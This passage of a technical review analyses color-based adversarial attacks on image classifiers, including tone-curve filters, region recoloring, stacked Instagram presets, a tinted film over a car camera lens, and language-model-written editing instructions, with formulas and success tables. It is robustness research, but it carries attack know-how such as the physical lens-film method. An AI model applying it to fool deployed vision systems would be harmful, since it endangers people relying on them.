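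5. Clip the parameters. Any value below $1/K$ becomes $1/K$, and any value above $\epsilon/K$ becomes $\epsilon/K$.
6. Apply the new curves to the original photo, not to the last filtered version, so that the edits don't pile up.
7. After the loop, return a filtered image that fools the classifier.

The starting value in line 1 is also the lower limit in line 5, so at first no parameter can go down. Raising some parameters still flattens all the other segments, because the formula divides by the sum of the parameters and the curve therefore depends only on their ratios. Scaling all of a channel's parameters by the same factor leaves its curve unchanged, so the entries of the gradient for that channel initially add up to zero. Unless they are all exactly zero, at least one has the sign that makes its segment steeper, so the attack can't get stuck at the start.

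The steps are large relative to each parameter's permitted range of 0.016 to 0.25. If the gradient is spread evenly over 192 parameters, a step of length 1 moves each one by about 0.07, so a single step can make some segments more than five times as steep as others. AdvCF also has no term that pulls the curves back after the attack succeeds.

As expected, this design makes stronger edits than ACE. In an early version of the preprint, where Zhao and colleagues still called the method a form of ACE, the largest change to images made against Inception-V3 averaged 90 steps, about twice ACE's 46. The white-box success rate was lower, at 88.7 percent against 93.2. But transfer to ResNet-50 was higher, at 37 percent against 16, since a stronger edit does not need to fit one network's weaknesses as precisely.

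### How steep the curves can get

Since only the ratios of the parameters matter, the limit $\epsilon$ is the largest factor by which one segment can be steeper than another in the same channel. At $\epsilon=1$, the curve is a straight line.

The steepest possible segment has its own parameter at the upper limit and all the others at the lower one. Putting these values into the slope formula gives

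$$s_{\max}=\frac{K\cdot\epsilon/K}{\epsilon/K+(K-1)/K}=\frac{K\epsilon}{\epsilon+K-1}$$

The flattest segment is the reverse case, with its own parameter at the lower limit and all the others at the upper one:

$$s_{\min}=\frac{K\cdot 1/K}{1/K+(K-1)\,\epsilon/K}=\frac{K}{1+(K-1)\,\epsilon}$$

With many segments, these slopes approach $\epsilon$ and $1/\epsilon$. The worked example with $K=4$ reaches the maximum slope for $\epsilon=4$, which is $s_{\max}=16/7\approx2.29$. At $K=64$ and $\epsilon=16$, the steepest slope is about 13 and the flattest about 0.06.

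The middle value of 0.5 can rise to at most $\epsilon/(1+\epsilon)$, when every segment below it is at the upper limit and every segment above it is at the lower limit. Reversing these limits gives its lowest possible value, $1/(1+\epsilon)$.

| $\epsilon$, with $K=64$ | Flattest slope | Steepest slope | Where 0.5 can end up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.91 | 1.10 | 0.48 to 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.97 | 0.33 to 0.67 |
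| 4 | 0.25 | 3.82 | 0.20 to 0.80 |
| 16 | 0.06 | 12.96 | 0.06 to 0.94 |
| 64 | 0.02 | 32.25 | 0.02 to 0.98 |

The first two rows nearly match the limits that Hu and colleagues chose for retouching. They kept the slopes between 0.5 and 2 for a curve shared by all three channels, and between 0.9 and 1.1 when each channel had its own. They reasoned that artists sometimes use a strong shared curve but seldom apply sharp curves to separate colors. AdvCF gives each channel its own curve, so the comparable setting would be about 1.1, not 16. It also uses 64 segments, while Hu and colleagues found eight sufficient for typical color curves.

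AdvCF takes the form of its filter from photo retouching but applies it with settings outside the range retouchers use. Zhao and colleagues call the attack interpretable because anyone could reproduce the result with the curves tool of an ordinary photo editor. At the main settings, this would require placing 63 corners on each of three curves. Hu and colleagues gave people retouching photos by hand three control points per curve, to keep the program easy to use.

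### Gradients against random search

AdvCF's success rate increases with both $\epsilon$ and $K$. In the early version of the preprint, the attack fooled Inception-V3 on 80.0 percent of the images with 32 segments and $\epsilon=8$, and on 88.7 percent with 64 segments and $\epsilon=16$. Using only 8 segments lowers the success rate by 15 percent and shortens the running time by 25 percent. At the main settings, the attack takes about 12 seconds per image, or one second when images are processed in batches.

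With a perfect search, raising $\epsilon$ or using more segments could not lower the success rate. Every curve allowed at $\epsilon=8$ is also allowed at $\epsilon=16$, and any 8-segment curve can be written as a 64-segment curve by repeating each parameter eight times. The steady improvement is therefore a useful check on the gradient search. A drop would have shown that the search misses the worst curves, though the improvement doesn't prove that it finds them.

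Zhao and colleagues tested a random search that draws the parameters uniformly from the same range. Even with ten times as many tries, it was far less successful than the gradient version, and it got worse as they added segments. The same had happened with ACE, where several repetitions of the random search gave almost identical results.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the decline to the number of possible curves, which grows exponentially with $K$ and makes the successful ones too hard to find. Another, simpler reason is probably that random bends cancel out. The output for an input of 0.5 depends on how the sum of the lower half of the parameters compares with the sum of the upper half. With $K=64$, each half contains 32 independent random numbers, so the two sums are nearly equal. At $\epsilon=16$, the output then typically lands within about 0.03 of 0.5, although the limits would allow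 0.06 or 0.94. With $K=8$, the typical deviation is about 0.09. Random search with many segments therefore mostly produces curves that wiggle finely around the original and hardly change the overall color.

A warm preset or a wrong white balance shifts a whole channel in one direction, and uniform sampling of 64 parameters almost never produces a tone curve that does this. The weak results therefore don't show that a classifier is safe from color edits that nobody has optimized against it. Sampling from curves that people actually use would be a much better test of ordinary edits.

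### Whether limits on settings limit the colors

The main argument for AdvCF is that it directly limits the numbers it adjusts. Zhao and colleagues contrast this with two earlier attacks, ReColorAdv, which adjusts a grid of colors but limits the result through a smoothness term and a bound on pixel changes, and cAdv, which is limited only by its color hints. With AdvCF, a tester can fix $K$ and $\epsilon$, search the resulting filter space for the worst curves, then widen the limits and repeat. Zhao and colleagues argue that without such a procedure, researchers may miss part of what an attacker can do and overestimate a model's robustness.

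The argument is sound as far as reproducibility goes, since another laboratory can repeat a test specified as "accuracy under AdvCF with 64 segments and $\epsilon=16$" or make it harder. The limits also imply a very loose bound on pixel changes. For any number of segments, no value can change by more than $(\sqrt{\epsilon}-1)/(\sqrt{\epsilon}+1)$. At $\epsilon=16$ this is 0.6, or 153 steps out of 255, compared with the usual cap of 4 steps.

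The limits on the curve parameters don't keep the colors plausible. At $\epsilon=16$, the red curve can raise 0.5 to 0.94 while the green and blue curves lower it to 0.06. A mid-gray pixel of (128, 128, 128) then becomes roughly (240, 15, 15), so a gray elephant can turn bright red with every parameter still in its permitted range. The attack may not need changes this large.

Zhao and colleagues reply that the limits don't have to be tight, because the filter keeps colors uniform even when the changes are large. Pixels with equal values do stay equal, but the filter can push similar values far apart. With 64 segments, each segment covers about four of the 256 levels in a channel, and the steepest segment allowed at $\epsilon=16$ stretches those four levels over about 52. If the blue in an evening sky varies by only those four levels, its smooth gradient could turn into visible bands.

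The same limit also has different effects on different photos. A foggy landscape may use only a narrow band of values, so most of the 64 parameters affect no pixel directly, while one or two can change the whole picture. Zhao and colleagues had suggested in the ACE paper that the filter should adapt by allowing more freedom in the range where most of a photo's pixels lie.

Limiting the filter's settings therefore controls how strong the attack is, but not how odd the image looks. In Zhao and colleagues' own user study, people preferred cAdv's images to AdvCF's in 68 percent of comparisons, although cAdv has no such limit.

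One way to avoid the problem with hue is to change only the image's lightness. *ALA* (2022) does this with a similar monotonic curve, and a variant can restrict the adjustment to part of the range. Another way is to treat objects separately. In an extension of ACE, Zhao and colleagues used a segmentation network to divide a photo into regions, gave each region its own curves, and weighted the penalty differently for each. A photo of a cat on a blanket looked more realistic when the cat had the stronger penalty, because blankets come in many colors. cAdv similarly protects the gray road, but here a person chose which region to protect. Using separate curves also removes the guarantee that equal colors stay equal across the photo.

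### Steering toward an Instagram style

Neither the penalty nor the hard limits reward an attractive picture. Zhao and colleagues therefore tried a version that moves the photo toward a look people already choose for themselves. They first apply an imitation of an Instagram filter to the photo, which gives a target image $x_{\text{enh}}$, and then optimize

$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{CW}}\big(F_\theta(x),y\big)+\lambda\,\big\|F_\theta(x)-x_{\text{enh}}\big\|_2^2$$

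The first term again pushes the classifier toward an error. The second sums the squared difference from the target over every color value in the image. The optimization starts from the original photo, not the styled one, so the curves make the whole edit. The ACE paper introduced this loss with the filters Hefe and Gotham, and the AdvCF paper used it with Nashville and Toaster.

For AdvCF, Zhao and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.0001 without searching for the best value, because they wanted a general style rather than the smallest possible change. It multiplies a sum over about 268,000 color values in an image of 299 by 299 pixels, so if the filtered photo differs from the target by 0.1 at every value, the second term is about 0.27. That is fairly small compared with a lead of several logits, so the attack can depart from the target style when necessary.

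Curves can imitate many such styles well. Hu and colleagues' retouching system reconstructed the Nashville filter by changing gamma (a standard brightness curve), exposure and white balance, and by boosting the shadows and the blue in dark areas. All of these changes act on each channel separately, as the attack's curves do. The match can't be perfect, because the curves leave 0 and 1 unchanged. They therefore can't fade black to gray or tint white paper yellow, which are both common effects in vintage styles.

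The styles alone do not explain the errors. The classifier's accuracy stayed above 86 percent with only the Instagram imitation applied, but fell below 9 percent with the optimized curves. In the early version of the preprint, the styled attack fooled Inception-V3 on 93 to 94 percent of the images, more often than AdvCF with its hard limits, but it transferred less well. Zhao and colleagues attribute the higher white-box rate to Adam and a larger number of steps. This variant's loss does not limit the parameters, so the argument for systematic testing does not apply to it.

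They also used it on a network that rates how attractive a photo is. The aim was to let photographers lower a picture's predicted quality, so that a platform would be less likely to promote stolen copies, without making the picture less attractive to people. This worked on only 25.6 percent of 1,000 high-quality photos with the Nashville style and 39.3 percent with Toaster, while two attacks that make small pixel changes worked on all of them. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the network has learned to judge overall color sensibly, so appealing changes to it rarely fool the network.

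## Searching color edits and camera films without model gradients

AdvCF needs gradients because random search in its filter space mostly produces curves that barely change the picture. Many testers don't have gradients, for instance when the classifier runs behind a company's upload form. They can still search for recolorings that fool the classifier by varying a few settings that each change the picture a lot, such as the tint of the whole sky or the color of a film in front of the lens.

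Such a search is easier when the classifier returns probabilities rather than only labels. Suppose a bluish tint lowers the probability of "cat" from 87 to 60 percent. A tester who sees the probabilities can keep the tint and build on it, but one who sees only the label "cat" both times can't tell that the tint helped. Searching on a substitute model takes no trial queries to the target classifier, but it works only if the edits it finds also fool the target.

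### Random shifts for each kind of region

ColorFool works with labels alone. Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro (2019), in *ColorFool*, started from the idea that people have firm expectations about the colors of some things and few about walls or curtains. A segmentation network divides the photo into regions, and the attack picks out four kinds: people, sky, vegetation and water. It leaves people unchanged and shifts the CIELAB color channels of the other regions at random, keeping the lightness:

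$$a'=a+\frac{n}{N}\,r_a,\qquad b'=b+\frac{n}{N}\,r_b,\qquad L'=L$$

Here $r_a$ and $r_b$ are the random shifts, $n$ is the number of the current try and $N$ is the maximum number of tries. The changes therefore start small and grow over later tries until the label flips.

The limits on the shifts depend on the region. Vegetation must end up on the green side of the $a$ axis and the yellow side of the $b$ axis, even at full strength. If a lawn has $a$ values from −40 to −10 and $b$ values from 10 to 45, $r_a$ can lie between −88 and 10, and $r_b$ between −10 and 82. Sky and water must end up on the green and blue sides. Everything else gets a shift drawn at random from almost the full range of both channels.

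These rules keep a lawn from turning purple, but they allow any green, including a fluorescent one. They are also designed for blue skies and green leaves. A sunset or an orange maple starts outside the allowed range, so every permitted shift pushes the sunset toward blue and the maple toward green. A lemon or a stop sign belongs to none of the four kinds and can turn any color. *Natural Color Fool* reports that ColorFool tends to distort colors in these unprotected areas. If the segmentation network misses a face, the attack will recolor it without limits too.

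ColorFool fooled ResNet-50 on 91.7 percent of 3,000 ImageNet photos. A version without the rules for the four kinds of region reached 94.8 percent, so the rules lowered the success rate by only about three points. Shamsabadi and colleagues considered the colors of the unrestricted version unrealistic, but NIMA, an automatic quality score, averaged 5.24 for both versions and 5.23 for the untouched photos. The score evidently doesn't capture the difference the rules are supposed to make, and the researchers did not test the images with people.

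Although the attack involves randomness, when Shamsabadi and colleagues ran it 500 times on each of 13 photos, most runs on a given photo ended in the same wrong label.

ColorFool fools newer networks less often. In *GLoFool*, Agarla and Cavallaro (2024) found that it fooled ResNet-18 on 93.0 percent of images but ConvNeXt-L, a larger and more accurate network, on only 50.7 percent. Their label-only attack begins each try by applying six photo enhancements, including contrast, saturation and sepia, in random order and at random strengths. It then shifts the color of each region by a random amount within a disc on the $a$–$b$ plane, and widens the disc over as many as 1,500 tries. The stronger of its two versions fooled ConvNeXt-L on 90.6 percent of images, with a smaller average color change than ColorFool's.

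GLoFool edits regions without identifying what they show, so labeling mistakes can't affect it. For the same reason, it can't protect skin, and only the size of the disc and the strength of the enhancements limit how odd a face can look.

### Colors borrowed from real photos

Natural Color Fool replaces hand-written rules with examples from ADE20K, a collection of photos in which people have outlined and named the objects. For each of 150 classes, the method sorts the objects into 20 groups by color and keeps the colors of one object from each group. A car can therefore take its colors from any of 20 real cars.

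To recolor a photo, the attack segments it, draws one set of colors for each class it finds, and mixes the sets in proportion to the area each class covers. If a road covers 60 percent of a photo and the sky 40 percent, and the drawn sets have average $b$ values of 5 and −30, the target average is $0.6\times5+0.4\times(-30)=-9$. The attack then moves the photo's colors to match the mixture:

$$x'=T\,(x-\mu_x)+\mu_H,\qquad T\,\Sigma_x\,T^{\top}=\Sigma_H$$

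Here $x$ is the CIELAB color of a pixel, $\mu_x$ and $\mu_H$ are the average colors of the photo and the mixture, and $\Sigma_x$ and $\Sigma_H$ are their covariance matrices, which describe how much each channel varies and how the channels vary together. Many matrices $T$ satisfy the second equation, and the attack uses the one that changes the colors least overall.

Applying the same $T$ to every pixel weakens the claim to natural colors. The formula matches the average and spread of the whole mixture, but it doesn't match sky colors to the sky. If the library supplies a red car and green hills, the recolored photo has roughly the right amounts of red and green, but possibly in the wrong places. People get no special protection, and the lightness can also change. However, a single smooth map avoids the seams that can appear between regions when each gets its own shift.

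*Natural Color Fool* calls the attack black-box, while Agarla and Cavallaro list it as white-box. The labels refer to different models, since the attack never queries the target but uses the gradients of a substitute. It first draws 50 color mixtures and keeps the one with the best margin loss on the substitute, which requires only the substitute's outputs. It then computes the substitute's gradients with respect to the matrix $T$ and adjusts $T$ in 15 steps, with no entry moving by more than 0.2. The attack runs this process ten times with new draws and keeps the best result.

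Removing these parts one at a time shows how much each contributes, with Inception-v3 as the substitute and ResNet-50 as the target. The percentages are the share of images each network misclassified, including those it misclassified before the attack.

| Images | Inception-v3 (substitute) | ResNet-50 (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 19.2% | 7.5% |
| One random draw of colors | 27.3% | 24.2% |
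| Best of 50 draws | 51.6% | 33.0% |
| Best of 50 draws, ten rounds | 66.1% | 39.1% |
| Best of 50 draws, then gradients | 70.5% | 39.7% |
| Full attack | 83.8% | 47.7% |

A tester without gradients would get the results in the fourth row, which retain most of the full attack's effect. Gradients help more on the substitute than on the target, as one would expect if they partly exploit quirks of one network. Most of the effect on ResNet-50 comes from the library. With an empty library, the attack can only fine-tune the original colors, and ResNet-50 errs on 14.2 percent of the images.

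The second row is the most relevant to ordinary edits. A single draw of colors from real photos, without any search, more than triples ResNet-50's errors. But the draw is often a much stronger edit than a typical preset, so this result doesn't estimate how often classifiers fail on edited photos in practice.

### Preset filters and their strengths

Instead of inventing colors, an attacker can combine looks that people already apply to their photos. Baia (2023), in *One-for-Many*, programmed imitations of ten Instagram filters, including Clarendon, Juno and Gingham, and searched for a sequence of them that changes the label. Each filter $f$ has two settings:

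$$x'=(1-\alpha)\,x+\alpha\,\beta f(x)$$

The setting $\beta$ controls how strongly the filter changes attributes such as contrast or saturation, and $\alpha$ is the share of the filtered image in the final blend. At $\alpha=0$ the photo is unchanged.

These presets can change an image in ways that the tone curves of ACE and AdvCF can't. Slumber blends in a plain light brown image, which turns black into a brownish gray. Hudson is bluer toward the edges, so two pixels of the same color can end up different colors. Some presets also sharpen edges, so their success is not entirely due to color.

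The search is a genetic algorithm, which treats candidate edits as a population and breeds new ones from them. An outer search splices together the beginning of one filter sequence and the end of another, and occasionally swaps a filter. An inner search then adjusts the two settings of every filter in the new sequence. With $N_{\text{out}}$ sequences over $G_{\text{out}}$ generations, and $N_{\text{in}}$ groups of settings over $G_{\text{in}}$ inner generations, the number of queries is at most

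$$Q_{\max}=N_{\text{out}}+G_{\text{out}}\,(N_{\text{out}}G_{\text{in}}N_{\text{in}}+N_{\text{out}})$$

Ten sequences over ten generations, with five groups of settings over three inner generations, would take up to 1,610 queries for one photo.

For attacks on single photos, the evolutionary algorithm's fitness score is 1 if the label changes and 0 otherwise. Every candidate therefore scores 0 until one succeeds, and the attack is then complete. Because the score doesn't separate near misses from other failures, evolution seems unlikely to do much better than trying random filters.

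The fitness is more informative when one sequence has to work on many photos, because the share of photos that fool the classifier can rise gradually. *Effective Universal Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks using a MOE Approach* (2021) describes a search of this kind that also accounts for how often a detector flags the images. Baia, Milani and Poggioni (2021) added a measure of image quality in *Combining Attack Success Rate and Detection Rate for effective Universal Adversarial Attacks*.

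A familiar preset should keep the colors plausible when it is used alone at its normal strength, but Baia found that filters at their default settings made a weaker attack. The search therefore needs unusual settings. The examples also stack three to six filters, though hardly anyone applies as many as five Instagram filters to one picture, and their looks range from subtle and warm to dramatic and vivid.

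### A tinted film in front of the lens

All of these attacks edit a finished image file. *Adversarial Color Film* (Hu and Shi, 2022) proposes changing the light before it reaches the camera by putting a translucent colored sheet in front of the lens. This attack is also abbreviated AdvCF, but it is unrelated to the tone-curve attack of that name.

A film has only four settings: the red, green and blue values of its color, and a strength, where a higher number means a less transparent film. Hu and Shi write them as a string of 26 bits, with eight for each color value and two for one of four strengths, such as 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. Their example is

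$$10010111\;\;00011001\;\;01011101\;\;10\;\longrightarrow\;(151,\,25,\,93),\ \text{strength }0.5$$

which is a purplish red. There are $256^3\times4=2^{26}$ such films, or about 67 million.

The attack searches them with a genetic algorithm. Its fitness score uses the classifier's confidence in the true label, which makes it much more informative than Baia's. The search starts with random strings, applies each film to the photo digitally, and stops as soon as one changes the label. Otherwise, it replaces the tenth of the films that left the confidence highest with new random ones. It then mixes the bits of pairs of strings with a probability of 0.7 and alters bits with a probability of 0.1. Flipping the first bit of a color value changes it by 128 steps and flipping the last changes it by one, so the same operation can make large or small changes. Hu and Shi tested the search with 100 films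 over 100 rounds, which is at most 10,000 queries.

Hu and Shi don't give the formula that combines the film with the photo, calling it only "a simple function" $S$. An obvious candidate is a weighted average of the photo and the film's color. At strength 0.5, a pure blue film would then turn a black pixel into (0, 0, 128), as colored haze would. A formula modeled on a clear gel in front of a real lens, which mostly absorbs light, would keep black nearly black. The two formulas remove very different amounts of contrast, so someone repeating the experiment could get quite different success rates with each.

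#### Results on digital images

In the digital test, the attack changed ResNet-50's label for 95.9 percent of 1,000 ImageNet photos that the network had labeled correctly. In one example, a blue film made the network misclassify a mud turtle as a jellyfish. Hu and Shi point out that most jellyfish in the ImageNet training photos have a blue background. The idea that classifiers link classes with background colors fits this example better than it fits cAdv's, in which a blue tint led to the label "tench."

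Success depends heavily on how opaque the film is:

| Strength | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 15.8% | 27.6% | 38.9% | 54.6% | 69.2% | 82.1% | 92.4% |

Even the strongest film in the table succeeds less often than the main attack, although the example strengths for that attack go no higher than 0.6. Hu and Shi don't explain how they chose the colors for this test. They may have searched less thoroughly, or the main attack may have used stronger films than the example suggests.

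In another test, they applied 27 fixed-color films at strength 0.4 to 50,000 photos, 50 from each ImageNet class. This produced 1.35 million images, which they later used to train a network. Every film lowered ResNet-50's accuracy. Magenta lowered it the most, by 36.56 percentage points, from about 86 percent to 49.27 percent. The starting accuracy is suspiciously high, since Shamsabadi and colleagues measured 72.6 percent for a ResNet-50. Many of the photos may have come from the network's training data.

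The fixed films are much closer to the threat that Hu and Shi describe, a film on the camera of a self-driving car. That film would stay the same as the scene changes, whereas the 95.9 percent result comes from choosing a new film for every photo. At strength 0.4, choosing a film for each photo doesn't seem to matter greatly. The fixed magenta film made the network misclassify about 43 percent of the photos it had classified correctly, compared with 54.6 percent success for films chosen per photo in the strength test.

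#### Printed films and real objects

For the physical tests, Hu and Shi printed films and photographed objects through them with an iPhone 6s. The search averages the classifier's confidence over random changes in brightness, position and color to account for differences between the simulation and the real camera.

Indoors, with objects such as a cleaver, a plastic bag and a street sign, the attack succeeded on 21 of 26 photos (80.8 percent), with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 62 to 91 percent. Outdoors, it succeeded on 91 of 105 photos (86.7 percent). A confidence interval for the outdoor result would be narrower but misleading, because all 105 photos show one of three objects: a black swan, an ashcan or a street sign. Repeated photos of the same object are weak evidence of how the film would affect other objects, such as a truck or a pedestrian.

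In a separate test with a stop sign, the success rate was 85.19 percent from straight ahead and at 45 degrees, and 77.78 percent at 30 degrees. These percentages are consistent with 27 photos per angle, which would make the dip at 30 degrees a difference of two photos.

The strangest result is that the attack transferred better in physical photos than in digital images. Digital images that fooled ResNet-50 also fooled the closely related ResNet-101 only 36 percent of the time. For the physical photos, the rate was between 92 and 100 percent, and most of the other networks also failed on nearly all of them. Attacks seldom transfer better after being printed and photographed. The printed film may have degraded the photos so much that any network would have trouble classifying them, or the stop sign may have been difficult to classify even without the film. Photos taken through a clear sheet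 and a randomly colored one would help separate these explanations, but Hu and Shi report neither.

The tint has to look plausible only to someone viewing the camera's picture, because people on the street see the stop sign in its usual colors. Hu and Shi compare the result to a photo taken in haze or out of focus, and concede that it may be less stealthy than some attacks with stickers or laser beams. A person inspecting the car could also see the film. Anyone who can reach the lens could cover it instead, so the attack makes most sense for someone who wants the camera to appear to work.

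In *ADVFilter*, Zhang and Wang addressed the problem that a filter has to work on images the attacker hasn't seen. They used gradients to optimize one filter for a whole class. The filter warps the picture instead of recoloring it. They tested it only in simulation, on handwritten nines, where a filter with 16 control points fooled the classifier about 90 percent of the time. They left building a real filter for future work.

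### Written editing instructions

By September 2026, the search had moved from numerical values to written instructions. In *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, Song, Go and Jung (2026) introduced Adversarial Scenario Attack, which looks for an editing instruction that makes a classifier fail. The attacker sees the classifier's confidence scores and may query it at most 100 times per photo.

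In each round, a vision-language model (Gemma 4 E4B) takes the photo and writes three editing instructions, one for the background, one for the weather or atmosphere, and one for the material and color of surfaces. An image editor, FLUX.2, carries them out. The attack scores each result by how far the classifier's score for the top wrong class exceeds its score for the true class. It then shows the vision-language model which instruction did best and which did worse, so that the model can write more specific versions of the best one.

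The attack also combines instructions. It might take the best instruction of a round, "heavy snowfall", add "a coat of matte copper paint", and keep the combination only if the score improves. When an edit fools the classifier, the language model compares it with the original to check that the main object is still there and the edit is believable. If either check fails, the search continues. Song and colleagues also count an attack as a failure if the classifier predicts another ImageNet class mentioned in the instruction, since "lighthouse" could be a correct label for an image edited to add one.

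| Classifier | Success | Average queries when successful |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.1% | 9.1 |
| ConvNeXt | 87.2% | 13.8 |
| Swin | 89.3% | 12.8 |
| DeiT | 88.0% | 11.7 |
| Vision Mamba | 90.9% | 11.2 |
| MambaVision | 77.9% | 14.5 |
| Adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2 | 95.9% | 7.8 |
| Adversarially trained Inception-v3 | 97.7% | 6.1 |

The two networks trained to resist small pixel changes were the easiest to fool. Song and colleagues also ran the older attacks against three of the newer networks. ColorFool succeeded on 49.8 percent of images for ConvNeXt, 60.6 percent for Swin and 69.4 percent for Vision Mamba, while Natural Color Fool reached 66.2, 83.6 and 77.7 percent, respectively. ColorFool's ConvNeXt result agrees with the weak result that Agarla and Cavallaro had found on a larger ConvNeXt.

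We can't tell how much of the new attack's success comes from color, because Song and colleagues give no separate figure for the material-and-color instructions. Their ablations remove the guidance for writing instructions and the step that combines them, but don't remove any of the three kinds of edit. Even a separate figure would mix color with texture, because turning a car copper changes its reflections as well as its hue. A run restricted to instructions such as "make the car green", with a check that the shapes stay the same, would measure the effect of color alone.

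The instructions can be reused to some extent. Song and colleagues applied the ones they had found against Swin to 21,500 other photos of the same classes. ResNet-50 mislabeled 49.5 percent of the results, compared with 33.4 percent for instructions from a cruder version of the search. Both figures appear to include photos that ResNet-50 would have mislabeled without the edits, so the gap between them is more informative than either figure alone.

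The editor's training and the language model's checks keep these images plausible. The editor can produce convincing snow or copper, but it redraws the picture and may alter the object. The edited images scored about 0.78 to 0.80 on a measure of similarity to the original photo, where 1 means identical, while ColorFool and Natural Color Fool scored 0.95 or more. The check for such changes is not independent, because the same language model writes the instructions and checks whether the results look natural.

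## Measuring how well the attacks fool classifiers

When Bhattad and colleagues ran the 2018 hue-and-saturation shift on ImageNet photos, it succeeded 1.2 percent of the time. *Natural Color Fool* reports that after the same attack, four ImageNet classifiers mislabeled between 78 and 93 percent of the photos. Both figures can be right because the first test was targeted, meaning the classifier had to output one chosen class out of 1,000, while the second accepted any wrong label. Several choices in how a test is set up, including whether it is targeted, can change the success rate more than the choice of attack does.

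### Choices that change the number

Some tests count photos that the classifier already mislabeled before the attack. *Natural Color Fool* does this, but it also gives the error rate on unaltered photos, so one can roughly correct for it:

$$s \approx \frac{r-c}{1-c}$$

If photos the classifier got wrong before the attack stay wrong, the success rate on photos it had labeled correctly is $s = (r - c)/(1 - c)$, where $r$ is the error rate after the attack and $c$ is the error rate before it. ResNet-50 mislabeled 15.5 percent of the images that ACE had made against Inception-v3 and 7.5 percent of the untouched photos, so the corrected success rate is about 8.6 percent. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) benchmarks over 100 transfer attacks with a formula that, like $r$, counts every image.

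Researchers can also raise the rate by leaving out difficult photos. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (Aydin, Sen and colleagues, 2021) tested an attack that replaces each pixel's color with that of a nearby point but keeps the pixel's brightness. This can do little to a nearly gray photo, so the study excluded the 97 of its 1,000 photos that had too little color. The attack fooled the classifier on 96.1 percent of the rest. If it had failed on all 97, the rate for the full 1,000 would have been 86.8 percent.

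Fazlija and colleagues made the test harder instead. They kept only photos that showed a single ImageNet object and that their target network classified correctly with high confidence. The single-object rule prevents false successes. If a photo shows a teddy bear in a cradle, an attack that changes the label from "cradle" to "teddy bear" hasn't caused an error.

Transfer rates also depend on the substitute model. At the same settings, ResNet-50 mislabeled 41.2 percent of cAdv's images when the substitute was the related ResNet-18, but 20.8 percent when it was Inception-v3. Nearly every attack has a setting that permits stronger edits, so comparing a weak version of one attack with a strong version of another mostly measures the difference in settings.

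### How well cAdv transfers

Bhattad and colleagues compared cAdv with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest pixel change that fools the classifier. In this table, each row shows which network the attack used to create the images, and each column shows which network classified them.

| Attack and source network | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cAdv, ResNet-50 | 99.8% | 28.6% | 31.0% |
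| cAdv, DenseNet-121 | 18.1% | 99.8% | 29.4% |
| cAdv, VGG-19 | 22.9% | 26.4% | 100.0% |
| Carlini–Wagner, ResNet-50 | 98.9% | 16.5% | 11.0% |

The rows of the original table must be the source networks, because the older attacks have only one row each, labeled ResNet-50, and according to the text, the images for this comparison came from attacks on ResNet-50. The rate from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 is therefore 28.6 percent. The caption is easy to read the wrong way round, which would give 18.1 percent.

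cAdv transfers better, but the two attacks are far from equally strong. The largest change to any color value averaged 114 steps out of 255 for cAdv and 14 for Carlini–Wagner. An attack that stops at the smallest sufficient change leaves its images just across one network's decision boundary, and there is little reason for them to fool another network. Bhattad and colleagues did make stronger pixel attacks for their user study, with changes of up to 88 steps on average, but they give no transfer rates for them. The comparison shows that large recolorings transfer better than tiny pixel changes. It doesn't show that color is a better thing to change.

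Pixel attacks have also improved a lot since then. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the basic iterative attack I-FGSM fooled VGG-16 on 36.5 percent of images when made against ResNet-50 with a cap of 16 steps. A later method called GRA reached 84.6 percent under the same cap, and 70.9 percent on Swin, a vision transformer. Wang and colleagues also found that some newer methods did no better than established baselines under the same settings. Their cap doesn't suit unrestricted color attacks, so we can't use the benchmark to compare recoloring with the best pixel attacks.

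### Six attacks at matched strength

Zhao and colleagues compensated for unequal strength by tuning the other attacks until they transferred about as well as AdvCF. They made the images against Inception-V3 from the 1,000 competition photos they had used for ACE. To match AdvCF, they had cAdv take hints from two color groups instead of four and gave I-FGSM a cap of 16 steps. DDN, another pixel attack, limits the Euclidean distance.

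| Attack | Time per image | Inception-V3 (white-box) | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 10 s | 100.0% | 30.1% | 34.5% | 36.7% | 33.2% |
| DDN | 10 s | 100.0% | 25.9% | 34.8% | 36.4% | 34.6% |
| cAdv | 15 s | 93.0% | 58.6% | 31.2% | 30.2% | 34.2% |
| ReColorAdv | 15 s | 90.0% | 56.5% | 36.8% | 37.0% | 30.3% |
| ColorFool | 40 s | 60.2% | 69.6% | 41.6% | 27.2% | 29.3% |
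| AdvCF | 12 s | 88.7% | 62.1% | 35.8% | 29.7% | 30.3% |

The last four columns can't be used to rank the attacks, because Zhao and colleagues chose the settings to give similar results. All six attacks average between 32 and 35 percent across ResNet-50, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121. If ReColorAdv had been weaker, they would have loosened its limits further.

A single strength setting can't match an attack to four networks at once, and even after tuning, all the color attacks fool AlexNet about twice as often as the pixel attacks do. AlexNet seems unusually sensitive to color, which also helps explain its high error rates under ACE.

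A tuned comparison is useful for showing what each attack needs, or gives up, to reach the same transfer rate. ColorFool takes the longest and has by far the lowest white-box rate, as expected from a random search with 500 tries. The other three color attacks are close together, and their order could easily change with a larger budget. Each had only 100 gradient steps, and Zhao and colleagues raised cAdv's learning rate tenfold so it would converge in time. At its default settings in *Natural Color Fool*, cAdv reached 99.8 percent on Inception-v3.

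Transfer success also depends on which network is the source and which is the target. AdvCF images made against any of the other four networks fooled Inception-V3 only 15.5 to 17.2 percent of the time. A comparison that uses Inception-V3 as the source therefore leaves out the hardest target. Zhao and colleagues think its elaborate architecture makes it harder to fool.

### The same attacks at their default settings

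*Natural Color Fool* compares six color attacks without tuning them. The table gives each network's error rate on images made to fool Inception-v3. These rates include photos that the network already got wrong before the attack. ViT-S and DeiT-S are small vision transformers.

| Images | Inception-v3 (white-box) | ResNet-50 | ViT-S | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
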